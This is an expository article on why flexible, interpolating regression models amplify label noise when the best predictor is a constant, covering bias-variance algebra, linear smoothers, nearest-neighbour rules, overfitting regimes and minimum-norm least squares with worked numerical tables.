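# Why flexible, interpolating models amplify label noise when the best predictor is trivial

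## Squared loss, label noise and the trivial best predictor

Regression means predicting a number, called the target or label, from other measurements, called the inputs. A learning method takes a training sample of n input–label pairs and returns a function, the fitted model, that predicts a label for any new input. Some methods can return only a narrow class of functions, such as straight lines. Flexible methods, such as large neural networks, kernel methods and nearest-neighbour rules, can approximate almost any function, and many of them can reproduce every training label exactly.

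Flexibility helps when the target depends on the inputs in a complicated way, as in image recognition or electricity demand forecasting. In other problems, such as predicting next month's stock-market return, the inputs contain almost no information about the target. The best possible prediction is then close to a constant, and a flexible model that fits the training labels fits mostly noise. The harm varies greatly between flexible methods, even those that fit the training sample equally well.

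### The best prediction under squared loss

A model f predicts a label y from an input x. Under squared loss, the loss of a prediction f(x) is (y − f(x))², and the risk of f is its average loss over new pairs (x, y). The regression function f*(x) is the average of y over all cases with input x. The label noise is the difference ε = y − f*(x). It averages zero at every x, and for simplicity we assume its variance σ² is the same at every x.

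For any function f, the error y − f(x) equals ε + (f*(x) − f(x)). Squaring this gives a cross term, 2ε(f*(x) − f(x)), which averages to zero because ε does so at each x while the other factor stays fixed there. With E for the average over new pairs, this leaves

E(y − f(x))² = σ² + E(f*(x) − f(x))².

The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f agrees with f*. The regression function f* is therefore the best predictor, and the excess risk of any other function (its expected squared error minus σ²) is its mean squared distance from f*. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory of neural networks, starts its treatment of noisy interpolation from this identity.

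Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, proves the same fact for forecasts of a whole stretch of future values and then examines the form of the best forecast. If the series has seasons and trends, the best forecast includes them, so a flexible model has structure to learn. For a martingale, a process whose expected next value given the past is its current value, the best forecast at every horizon is the last observed value, so the best forecast of the change is zero. Andreoletti treats the martingale as an idealisation of asset prices. Statistical tests often reject the exact martingale model, but any predictability they detect in average returns is weak and unstable.

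A constant, zero and the last observed value are trivial predictors because they ignore all or nearly all of the input. Subtracting the last value from the target turns the last-value forecast into a forecast of zero, so the algebra for a constant covers all three. Skipping the subtraction can hurt, because a model that predicts price levels has to reconstruct the last price from its inputs just to match the trivial forecast.

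### Noise, bias and variance

A fitted model depends on the sample that produced it. Write f̂ for the fitted model and f̄(x) for its prediction at x averaged over all possible training samples of size n. The gap f̂(x) − f*(x) is then the sum of f̄(x) − f*(x), which is a fixed number, and f̂(x) − f̄(x), which averages zero over training samples. The cross term drops out once more, and the expected squared error at x is

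σ² + (f̄(x) − f*(x))² + Var f̂(x).

The middle term is the squared bias. The last is the variance, which measures how much the prediction at x changes from one training sample to another.

The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) works through this algebra and adds the matching result for training error. On average, the squared error on the training labels is lower than the error on fresh labels at the same inputs by twice the average covariance between the noise in a label and the fitted value at that label's input. Memorising noise increases this covariance, so a method that does it has a low training error because of a flaw.

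Textbooks usually present bias and variance as a trade-off in which more flexibility lowers bias and raises variance. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows that more flexibility can fail to lower bias on new inputs. In a simulation with 100 training points and five input variables, Curth predicted each new label by averaging the labels of its k nearest training points. Using only the nearest neighbour, the most flexible choice, did not give the lowest bias, because even the closest training point can be some distance from the new input. Increasing k from one to ten lowered both bias and variance.

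### When the target is a constant

Now let f*(x) = c for every x. The excess risk of the fitted model becomes E(f̂(x) − c)², its mean squared distance from c. Because f* is constant, wiggles in the fitted function can't track a real pattern, and they increase this distance on average unless they happen to cancel another error.

Bartlett and colleagues also split the excess risk of methods that choose from a class of functions into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the excess risk of the best function in the class. Estimation error is the additional excess risk from having to choose using a finite sample. A class that contains c has no approximation error, and neither does any larger class containing it. Enlarging the class therefore cannot reduce approximation error, which is the usual reason for adding flexibility. Andreoletti describes the result as added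 variance with no reduction in bias.

Least squares on irrelevant inputs gives a sense of how much label noise can add to the risk. Suppose that c = 0 and that least squares fits d coefficients to d Gaussian inputs unrelated to the label. A standard formula implies an excess risk of σ²d/(n − d − 1), which Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) use as a yardstick for other methods in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. With 100 observations, the excess risk is about 1% of σ² for one coefficient, 11% for ten and 102% for fifty, even though all three classes contain the true function, zero. When d stays fixed as n grows, the class is a parametric linear class, and its excess risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

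A larger class does not always increase variance, because variance also depends on how the method chooses among the functions in the class. A method could search an enormous class and still return the sample mean every time, so enlarging the class would not change the variance. Enlarging it can even reduce the variance. If a method chooses functions with small coefficients, extra inputs let it spread the noise thinly over many of them. This is part of the reason for double descent, the second fall in test error that some methods show once features outnumber observations. Choosing small coefficients can also introduce bias, because they tend to pull predictions towards zero and c may not be zero.

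### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

For a large family of methods the variance has an exact expression. A linear smoother is a method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

f̂(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ,

with weights that depend on the inputs but never on the labels. The sample mean is a linear smoother, and so are nearest-neighbour averages, least squares and kernel regression with a preset kernel and penalty. If the target is constant, each label is c plus its own noise, yᵢ = c + εᵢ, so

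f̂(x) − c = c(Σwᵢ(x) − 1) + Σwᵢ(x)εᵢ.

Suppose that the noise terms are independent of one another. Squaring and averaging then removes every product of two different noise terms, and the excess risk is

c² E(Σwᵢ(x) − 1)² + σ² E Σwᵢ(x)².

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero if the weights sum to one or if c is zero. The remaining term is the variance, σ² times the expected sum of squared weights. Bartlett and colleagues derive this variance term for an arbitrary regression function, and it is exact when the noise variance is the same at every input. *Mind the spikes* (2023), a study of kernels and neural networks, gives the corresponding lower bound. For any target, the excess risk of a linear smoother is at least σ² times the expected sum of squared weights, and a complicated regression function can only add bias to that amount.

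Among weights that sum to one, equal weights are the best for a constant target. The reason is the identity

Σwᵢ² = 1/n + Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)²,

which follows from expanding the square on the right. Its last term is zero only when every weight equals 1/n. The method is then the sample mean, and its excess risk is σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and 100 labels, the sample mean has an expected squared error of 1.01, against 1.00 for someone who knows c.

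The reciprocal of Σwᵢ² is the effective number of labels a prediction averages. An average over k neighbours has k weights of 1/k, so its variance is σ²/k, as Curth notes, and with k = n it is the sample mean again. Weights of mixed sign can give a much higher variance than any average. For example, if a line through labels at x = 0 and x = 1 is extended to x = 3, the prediction there is −2 times the first label plus 3 times the second. These weights sum to one, so a constant target causes no bias, but their squares sum to 13, so the variance is 13σ².

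Shrinking the sample mean toward zero can reduce its excess risk. If every label gets weight s/n, with s between zero and one, the excess risk is c²(1 − s)² + s²σ²/n, which is smallest at s = c²/(c² + σ²/n). If c is zero, the best choice is to ignore the labels. A forecast of zero beats the sample mean whenever c² is smaller than σ²/n. For returns, whose average is small relative to their month-to-month variation, zero can therefore be a harder benchmark to beat than the sample mean.

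Real regression functions are seldom perfectly flat, and the same algebra shows how much f* must vary for a flexible method to beat the best constant. The best constant has an excess risk equal to the variance of f*(x) across inputs. A linear smoother has an excess risk of at least σ² E Σwᵢ(x)². The smoother can therefore have the lower risk only if its expected sum of squared weights is below the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of f*(x) divided by σ². At a ratio of 0.01, the smoother has to average the equivalent of more than 100 labels per prediction. An average over the ten nearest neighbours has a sum of squared weights of 0.1, so at that ratio its risk is higher than the best constant's, whatever shape f* has.

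The formula does not apply to decision trees, which use the labels to choose their splits, so their weights depend on the noise. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar make this point in *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024). Most trained neural networks are excluded for the same reason. For these methods the excess risk is still E(f̂(x) − c)², but an experimenter has to measure it. In time series, forecasts over overlapping windows share some of their noise, so the sum must also include the covariances between noise terms.

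Patil and colleagues use such a measurement to define a scale of complexity. They train a method on pure noise, measure how far its error on new data exceeds its training error, and find how many coefficients least squares would need to show the same gap. The scale applies to any prediction method, including those that are not linear in the labels. For linear smoothers, the resulting number of coefficients does not depend on σ².

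### Empirical risk minimisation and interpolation

Empirical risk minimisation chooses, from a class of functions, one with the smallest average loss on the training data. Under squared loss, if the class consists of all constant functions, it chooses the mean of the training labels. If the class contains a function that passes through every training point, the smallest average loss is zero, and any function with f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i attains it. Such a function is called an interpolating model, and it reproduces the training labels exactly, including their noise.

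A rich class normally contains many interpolating models, which give different predictions at new inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that empirical risk minimisation cannot choose among them. The choice depends on the fitting algorithm, which may favour small coefficients or smooth functions even if nobody specified that preference. They add that calling such a preference "simplicity" does not prove that it leads to good predictions. When the target is a constant c, a preference helps if it keeps the fitted function close to c at new inputs, whatever the preference is called.

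The classical justification for empirical risk minimisation is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. The function with the lowest training error then also has nearly the lowest true error, even though the choice of function depends on that data.

This defence does not cover interpolating models trained on noisy labels. Their training error is zero and their true error is at least σ², so the gap between the two never closes, however large the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this argument for classification. For squared loss, Bartlett and colleagues show that the usual kind of uniform-convergence bound cannot fall below a positive constant for an interpolating model. The model may still predict well even when the bound is useless. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence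 in Random Feature Models* (2021), Yang, Bai and Mei describe a model in which the excess risk of an interpolating fit to noisy labels vanishes as the sample grows, while the classical bound becomes vacuous.

### What interpolation leaves open

The weights of a linear smoother can't depend on the values of the training labels. If the smoother interpolates, its prediction at the training input xᵢ must equal yᵢ whatever those values are, so it must give yᵢ a weight of one and every other label a weight of zero. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar prove this in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). All interpolating linear smoothers are therefore identical at the training inputs.

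If fresh labels are drawn at the training inputs, every interpolating model also has the same expected squared error, 2σ², because each prediction contains the old label's noise and each new label has its own. Patil and colleagues and Curth both conclude that evaluating on the training inputs cannot distinguish good interpolating models from bad ones. Curth also warns that coarsely recorded inputs, such as a yes-or-no answer in place of a measured quantity, can recur exactly in new data, and wherever they do, the old label's noise adds the full σ² to the expected error.

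Interpolation places no constraint on the weights away from the training inputs. For example, a function can equal the sample mean everywhere except at the n training inputs, where it jumps to the recorded label. If inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never coincides with a training input, so this function has an excess risk of exactly σ²/n even though it interpolates every noisy label. Bartlett and colleagues describe a less artificial example, a local average whose weighting kernel becomes infinite at distance zero, which produces narrow spikes at the training points on top of a smooth curve. In d dimensions, with averaging radius h, its variance is at most of order σ²/(nhᵈ). A constant target causes no bias at any radius, so h can stay wide as the sample grows, and the excess risk then falls at the same 1/n rate as the sample mean's.

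When inputs lie on a line, linear interpolation joins neighbouring training points with straight segments. At a new input a fraction t of the way between two training inputs, the prediction weights their labels by 1 − t and t. The sum of the squared weights averages 2/3 over the gap, so for a constant target the excess risk is about two thirds of σ², and more data does not reduce it. A single polynomial through all n points does worse, since its weights can take large positive and negative values.

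Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, name these outcomes by the limit of the excess risk as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of an interpolating model goes to zero, as with the spiked local average. It is tempered if the excess risk converges to a positive constant, as with the straight segments, and catastrophic if it grows without bound, as with the polynomial. For a linear smoother with weights that sum to one and a constant target, the three cases correspond to an expected sum of squared weights that goes to zero, converges to a positive constant or diverges. Because the names describe limits, a benign method may still have high excess risk at the available sample size.

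*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) draws the same distinction in terms of information. Every model that exactly interpolates real-valued labels stores an unlimited amount of information about them. Variance under squared loss corresponds to how much information about the training sample appears in predictions at new inputs, and that amount can be small. The paper also examines choosing between models without test labels by fitting each candidate separately to two halves of the sample and keeping the one whose two fits differ least. In regression, this rule selects well when the candidates have similar bias and fails otherwise. When the target is constant, all linear smoothers whose weights sum to one meet this condition because they have no bias.

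The weights between the training inputs depend on the method. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, noise included, so its expected squared error is twice that of the best constant.

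## The nearest-neighbour rule against a one-parameter line

The nearest-neighbour rule interpolates because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) remark in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that the rule is not useful for regression when the labels contain much noise. If the target is constant, for example, each prediction is that constant plus the noise in one training label.

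Suppose every label is c plus noise. The rule copies a label c + εⱼ, the new label is c + ε, and the error is ε − εⱼ. Only the inputs determine which label the rule copies, so εⱼ is an ordinary noise term with mean zero and variance σ², independent of ε. The expected squared error is

E(ε − εⱼ)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ².

This formula depends on neither the sample size nor the number of inputs. A larger sample brings the nearest neighbour closer, but when the target is constant, a close neighbour is no better than a distant one. Averaging the k nearest labels divides the variance of the copied noise by k, so the expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/k.

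The table gives the errors for σ² = 1 and n = 100. For the fitted slope, least squares fits a line through the origin, âx, to one Gaussian input unrelated to the label, with c = 0. The line's excess risk is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which equals 1/98 when d = 1.

| Method | Average error on training labels | Expected error on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 1.10 |
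| Sample mean | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Fitted slope | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Each training point is one of its own ten neighbours, so a tenth of its noise enters its own prediction and the training error falls to 1 − 1/10. Choosing the method with the lowest training error would therefore pick the worst one. With 10,000 labels, the first two entries in the last column would still be 2.00 and 1.10, while those for the sample mean and the slope would both be about 1.0001.

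The nearest-neighbour rule puts a weight of one on a single label, so its sum of squared weights is one. By the comparison in the previous section, it can beat the best constant only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds one, so the inputs must account for more than half of the label's variance. With ten neighbours, that threshold falls to about 9%.

### The same comparison for price forecasts

Andreoletti extends the comparison to forecasts of several prices at once, where a window of the last L prices is used to predict the next H. Proposition 2 of the paper assumes that each future price is the last observed price plus noise that averages zero given the window, and that the squared noise over the H steps adds up to Hσ² on average. So σ² is the noise variance averaged over the horizon. For example, in a random walk whose steps have variance s², the noise h steps ahead has variance hs². Over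 ten steps these variances add up to 55s², so σ² is 5.5s².

The nearest-neighbour rule finds the training window closest to the new one and copies the H prices that followed it. The one-parameter line has a single coefficient, whose true value is one. It multiplies the last price by the estimate â and predicts the result at all H steps.

Write x for the last price in the new window and xⱼ for the last price in the matched window. The nearest-neighbour error at each step is (x − xⱼ) plus the difference between the new noise and the copied noise. Andreoletti squares this, adds up the H steps and averages. The cross term drops out, which leaves

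H E(x − xⱼ)² + 2Hσ².

The first term arises because the rule copies price levels, so a match whose last price is off by δ adds Hδ² to the error. This term cannot be negative, so the error is at least 2Hσ². If the rule copied price changes instead, the term would disappear and the error would be exactly 2Hσ², as it is for any constant target. For the ten-step random walk, that error is 110s², compared with 55s² for predicting no change.

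For the line, the error at each step is (1 − â)x plus the new noise, so the expected total is

Hσ² + H E[(â − 1)²x²].

Let xᵢ now be the last price in the ith training window and ξᵢ the average of the H noise terms in its target. Least squares gives

â − 1 = Σxᵢξᵢ / Σxᵢ².

The numerator is a sum of n terms that average zero, so its typical size grows like √n, while the denominator grows like n. The ratio therefore shrinks like 1/√n and its square like 1/n, which gives a total of Hσ² + O(Hσ²/n), where O(·) means at most a constant multiple. For large n, the line's total is about half that of the nearest-neighbour rule. A forecaster who fixes the coefficient at one also avoids the O(Hσ²/n) term.

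### What the slope bound needs

Andreoletti derives the 1/n rate from five assumptions:

- ξᵢ averages zero given the past.
- The variance of ξᵢ given the past is at most σ².
- The distribution of ξᵢ given the past is symmetric around zero.
- Given the past, the last price is at least some distance b from zero with at least some fixed positive probability.
- When Σxᵢ² is unusually small, n/Σxᵢ² still has a bounded average contribution. This rules out a price that stays close to zero for a long time.

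The first assumption fails if targets overlap, because "the past" includes the earlier training targets. Using one window per trading day avoids this problem, but sliding the window forward one step at a time does not.

The proof also has a weak step. It takes an inequality that holds for fixed thresholds and applies it with a threshold proportional to Σxᵢ², which is random and can depend on the noise. A shorter argument gets around this for a price that always stays between two positive bounds, b and B. The denominator is then at least nb². The numerator has an expected square of at most nB²σ², because products of different terms average zero. Together these give

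E(â − 1)² ≤ σ²B²/(nb⁴),

and the argument uses only the first two assumptions. For a price whose maximum is 1.25 times its minimum, the slope then adds at most 2.5σ²/n per step.

The nearest-neighbour bound requires the choice of neighbour to be unrelated to the noise in the copied target. Independent training pairs satisfy this condition. It can fail in a single price series, because the noise in one target moves the prices from which later windows start, and those windows are also candidates for the nearest neighbour. The cross term then needs a separate argument. Copying the noise from another target would still increase the error, but the exact factor of two is guaranteed only for independent pairs.

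### Collapse and noise amplification need different conditions

Andreoletti concludes that flexible forecasters trained by empirical risk minimisation produce forecasts that collapse to the trivial forecast as data accumulate, and that they amplify noise, with an effect that "does not vanish asymptotically". These conclusions rest on assumptions that cannot both hold.

The argument for collapse is the classical uniform convergence argument. If Δₙ is the largest gap between training loss and risk over all functions in the class, the fitted function's excess risk is at most 2Δₙ. The paper assumes that Δₙ goes to zero as n grows, so when f* is the last-value forecast, the fitted forecasts approach it.

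For noise amplification, the class must contain the nearest-neighbour function of every possible training sample. That function has zero training loss and a risk of at least 2Hσ², so Δₙ is at least 2Hσ² at every sample size. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and so does the collapse argument. If uniform convergence held, every method that minimises training loss over the class would have vanishing excess risk, contradicting Proposition 2.

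The two conclusions can each be right in a different regime. While the sample is small relative to a network of fixed size, the network may be able to fit every label, and its predictions may contain a lot of noise. Once the sample is far larger than anything the network can memorise, the training loss rises towards the noise variance and uniform convergence becomes plausible. On this reading, more data solves the problem, but a larger network needs more data to get there. Andreoletti instead concludes that larger datasets and larger models both speed up convergence to the trivial forecast, although in the paper's preliminary runs on currency prices, larger models fell further behind the line.

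### Zero training loss does not select the nearest-neighbour rule

Proposition 2 concerns one interpolating function, the nearest-neighbour rule. To extend the argument to flexible models in general, Andreoletti adds that any sufficiently expressive class, including large neural networks, can approximate nearest-neighbour rules as closely as desired. That is correct, but a network can also represent many other interpolating functions, all with the same zero training loss.

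For some models, theorists know which interpolating solution training picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a result that, in linear regression with at least as many features as observations, stochastic gradient descent finds the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients. Unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, this algorithm does not look up the nearest training point.

The function from the previous section that equals the sample mean except at the training inputs is a direct counterexample, since it fits every label and predicts as well as the sample mean. A version for prices predicts no change unless the new window exactly equals a training window, in which case it repeats the changes that followed that window. If prices vary continuously, exact matches have probability zero, so this forecaster has no excess risk even though it fits every training target, and it beats the fitted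 slope. A large network can approximate it about as well as it can approximate the nearest-neighbour rule, so an argument from what networks can represent supports either conclusion.

A lookup table with jumps may seem too artificial to count, but a continuous function can do nearly as well. Let c = 0, and space 100 training inputs evenly along an interval of length one. At each training input, place a triangular spike whose height is the recorded label and whose half-width is r, and let the function be zero between spikes. It passes through every label as long as r is at most 0.01, the spacing between inputs. Apart from small effects at the ends of the interval, its excess risk is

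(2/3)nrσ².

At r = 0.01 neighbouring spikes meet, the function is ordinary linear interpolation, and the excess risk is 0.67σ². The excess risk falls to 0.067σ² at r = 0.001 and 0.0067σ² at r = 0.0001. All of these functions fit the noise exactly, but their excess risk is proportional to how far each label's noise spreads around it. Narrow spikes have to be steep. At r = 0.0001 a label of size one requires a slope of 10,000, which a training method that favours smooth functions will not produce.

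The function is still wrong at the spikes. Belkin and colleagues point out that, in classification, an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer in a small region around every mislabelled training point. For a method whose excess risk vanishes, these regions take up a shrinking share of the probability as the sample grows, yet some lie arbitrarily close to any given input. Random test inputs rarely land in one, but a deliberate search can find one easily. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this may explain adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that make a classifier fail.

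Proposition 2 therefore shows that a rich class can contain an interpolating function that does much worse than a line. Andreoletti claims no more than this when introducing the proposition. The stronger statement beside that introduction, that noise reuse is a generic feature of expressive and weakly regularised models, does not follow from the proposition.

### Averages that pass through every label

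Statisticians have also found interpolating methods that are less contrived than a lookup table. In 1998 Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak studied the prediction

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖⁻ᵈ / Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖⁻ᵈ,

where d is the number of input dimensions and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from the new input to the ith training input. This is a weighted average of all the labels. Like the spiked local average in the previous section, it has singular weights, which become infinite at distance zero and force the function through every label.

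*Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) restates their guarantee and extends it to inputs on smooth curved surfaces. If the labels are bounded and the inputs have a continuous distribution, the average absolute distance between f̂ and the regression function goes to zero. The predictions always lie within the range of the labels, so the average squared distance also goes to zero, and overfitting is benign.

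Convergence is very slow, even for a constant target. If the training inputs fill a ball around the new input evenly, the expected sum of squared weights is about 0.16 with 100 labels and still about 0.06 with a million. For the sample mean, the corresponding values are 0.01 and one millionth. For large n, the expected sum falls roughly like 1/ln n, because that is about the probability that a new input lands so close to a training input that a single label dominates the average.

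Belkin and colleagues analyse a method that extends linear interpolation to d dimensions. It divides the space between the training inputs into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and fits a flat piece to the d + 1 corners of each. As the sample grows, the excess risk is at most 2σ²/(d + 2). This bound is two thirds of σ² in one dimension, as found for straight segments, and one sixth of σ² in ten dimensions, because each prediction averages more corners. Overfitting is still tempered, but it becomes milder as the dimension rises, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule has an excess risk of σ² in every dimension.

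Their other method averages only the k nearest labels and uses a weaker singularity. It divides each label's distance by the distance to neighbour k + 1, then raises the result to the power −δ to get the label's weight. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* bounds the excess risk by a bias term and a noise term. The bias term depends on how quickly the regression function varies over the distance to the neighbours, so it is zero for a constant target. The noise term is of order σ²/k. Since k can grow in proportion to n, the excess risk for a constant target falls as 1/n, as it does for the sample mean. When the regression function varies, a suitable choice of k achieves the best rate that any method can guarantee for functions of the same smoothness.

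The bound requires δ to be less than d/2, which keeps the average squared weight finite. For large k, the variance is approximately

(σ²/k) × (d − δ)² / (d(d − 2δ)).

The second factor is the increase in variance due to interpolation, since a plain average of k neighbours has variance σ²/k and does not interpolate. With δ = 1, the factor is 4/3 in three dimensions and 81/80 in ten. In ten dimensions, then, passing through every noisy label gives only about 1% more variance than the plain average, because the region where one label dominates occupies a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional ball.

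### One exponent and three kinds of overfitting

Weighted averages of this form are Nadaraya–Watson estimators, in which each label's weight depends on the distance between its input and the new input. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, replace the exponent d in the 1998 method with any positive number β. The method interpolates for every β. They study binary classification, where labels are plus or minus one and noise flips each label with probability p. They predict the sign of the weighted sum and measure how often it differs from the label without noise.

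The distance to the ith nearest training input grows roughly like i raised to the power 1/d, so its weight falls like i raised to the power −β/d. If β is greater than d, the sum of these weights converges, and a fixed number of nearby labels determines the prediction however large the sample is. A flipped label then spoils only the predictions around it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered in this case, with an error at most proportional to p apart from logarithmic factors. The 1998 result shows that overfitting is benign at β = d.

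If β is less than d, distant labels collectively outweigh nearby ones. Barzilai and colleagues call the result catastrophic because, for some targets, the error stays above a positive constant however small p is. This definition differs from the one for squared loss because classification error cannot grow without bound. Their proof uses a target with negative labels in a small ball and positive labels in a surrounding ring, which holds most of the data, so the ring's labels outweigh the ball's. In a one-dimensional simulation with 2,000 points, a tenth of the inputs belonged to the negative region. As β fell below one, the error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level, the same error as misclassifying that whole region.

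That failure is bias, which is zero when the target is constant. Under squared loss, with weights that sum to one, the excess error then depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares. For β below d, this sum goes to zero as the sample grows, because no single label keeps a fixed share of the total weight. For β above d, its expected value approaches 1 − d/β, a standard limit for weights of this kind.

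| Exponent | Labels that dominate | Classification, least favourable target | Squared loss, constant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| β below d | Distant ones | Catastrophic | Excess risk goes to zero |
| β equal to d | None at any one distance | Benign | Excess risk goes to zero, about as fast as 1/ln n |
| β above d | A few nearby ones | Tempered | Excess risk approaches σ²(1 − d/β) |

At β = 2d the limit is half of σ², and as β increases further it approaches the full σ² of the nearest-neighbour rule.

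Whether to err towards a larger or smaller β therefore depends on the target. Barzilai and colleagues recommend erring towards a larger β when the data may lie in a space of unknown lower dimension, because tempered overfitting is less harmful than catastrophic overfitting. For a target that is close to constant, under squared loss, it is safer to err towards a smaller β. They also class a function that is constant outside the training set as catastrophic, because it cannot follow a target that varies, but on a constant target it can be almost as good as the sample mean.

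### Storing noise and expressing it

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaos Nikolaou compares five interpolating learners on one classification task. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant binary features. The label depends on the informative feature, but noise flips it with a probability of 0.2 or 0.1, depending on that feature's value, so the best possible classifier is wrong 15% of the time. With 4,096 training points, all five learners had a training error of 0.001 rather than exactly zero, because a few identical training inputs had conflicting labels.

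One of the learners, which Nikolaou calls memorize-and-smooth, is a classification version of the lookup table. It returns the recorded label at a training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among training points with the same informative feature. Excess risk here is the error rate on new data minus 0.15.

| Learner | Excess risk | Expressed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 |
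| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 | 0.406 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.131 | 0.660 |

The excess risks differ by a factor of more than 100. A random forest averages many trees that each fit the noise, and its excess risk was less than a twentieth of the single tree's.

Nikolaou explains the differences by separating storage from expression. Storage is the information about the training labels recoverable from the fitted model and the training inputs. A model that reproduces every label must store all the label noise, which in this task is 0.595 bits per label, or about 2,437 bits in total. Every interpolating learner stores the same amount, so storage cannot explain why some predict better.

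Expressed information is the entropy of a learner's predictions at a new input when it is retrained on many fresh samples. It measures how unpredictable those predictions are, and is zero if every sample leads to the same one. For the nearest-neighbour rule it approaches the full 0.595 bits as the sample grows, because each prediction is in effect a fresh noisy label. In the table, expressed information ranks the learners in the same order as excess risk.

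Variance does less harm in classification than under squared loss, because it matters only when it changes the predicted class. Suppose the correct label is the same everywhere and noise flips each label with probability 0.2. A majority vote among 25 neighbours is then wrong about four times in 10,000. Under squared loss, the average of the same 25 labels still has an excess risk of 4% of the noise variance σ².

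Nikolaou also tested regression with squared loss on a synthetic benchmark whose regression function is known. Nikolaou trained each learner on ten independent samples of 500 points, with label noise as large as the variation in the target (σ² = 1). The nearest-neighbour rule had a variance of 1.29, which is more than σ² because the regression function also differs from one neighbour to the next. A distance-weighted average of 25 neighbours, which also fits every training label exactly, had a variance of 0.06. Its squared bias was 0.31 because it smoothed over real structure in the target. With a constant target, the bias would be zero.

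## Least squares with more features than observations

The methods in the previous section interpolate because their designers chose weights that force them through the labels. Linear regression interpolates without any special design once it has at least as many features as observations. A feature is any number computed from the inputs, so a modeller can always create more. For Gaussian features, the excess risk has an exact formula, and when the target is zero, all of that risk is variance.

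Linear models also approximate some neural networks. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes very large networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. The output of such a network is close to a linear function of the weight changes, with one feature per weight. This approximation does not hold for networks that learn their own features during training.

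### The minimum-norm interpolator

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs and whose p columns are the features, and let y be the list of labels. A linear model with coefficients b predicts xᵀb, the sum of the features of x, each multiplied by its coefficient. If p is greater than n and no training input is a combination of the others, infinitely many coefficient vectors satisfy Xb = y. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

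β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Suppose there is one observation, with label 2 and k features all equal to 1. The coefficients must add up to 2. The minimum-norm solution sets each to 2/k, so their squares add up to 4/k, which shrinks as k grows.

Gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero with small enough steps, converges to β̂ because every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs and β̂ is the only interpolating solution of that form. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the average training loss, also approaches β̂ as λ goes to zero, which is why statisticians call the method "ridgeless" least squares. When p is below n, the same limit gives ordinary least squares, and in both cases the method is a linear smoother.

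### Variance on both sides of the interpolation point

Suppose the regression function is zero, so each label is pure noise εᵢ, and the features are independent standard Gaussians. These features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, here 1. Products of different features therefore average zero, and the average of (xᵀβ̂)² over new inputs equals ‖β̂‖², the sum of squared coefficients. The excess risk is the expected value of that sum.

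For p above n, β̂ can be built up one label at a time. Let vᵢ be the shortest coefficient vector that predicts εᵢ at the ith training input and zero at all the others. To predict zero there, vᵢ must be perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs, so only the part of xᵢ perpendicular to them is of any use in fitting εᵢ. If that part has length Dᵢ, then vᵢ has length |εᵢ|/Dᵢ. The vectors v₁ to vₙ add up to β̂, and products of different noise terms average zero, which leaves

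E‖β̂‖² = σ² Σ E(1/Dᵢ²).

The other inputs occupy n − 1 of the p dimensions, so Dᵢ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has an average of 1/(k − 2) if k is above two and an infinite average otherwise. With n labels, the excess risk for p above n + 1 is therefore

σ²n/(p − n − 1).

For p below n − 1, the argument works with columns in place of rows. The error in each coefficient depends on the part of its column that is perpendicular to the other p − 1 columns, which has n − p + 1 dimensions. The excess risk is

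σ²p/(n − p − 1),

the formula used for irrelevant inputs at the start. It holds for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance, because rescaling or mixing the features does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves both formulas in much the same way and shows that the expected excess risk is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1.

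The table gives the values for σ² = 1 and n = 100.

| Features p | Average error on training labels | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

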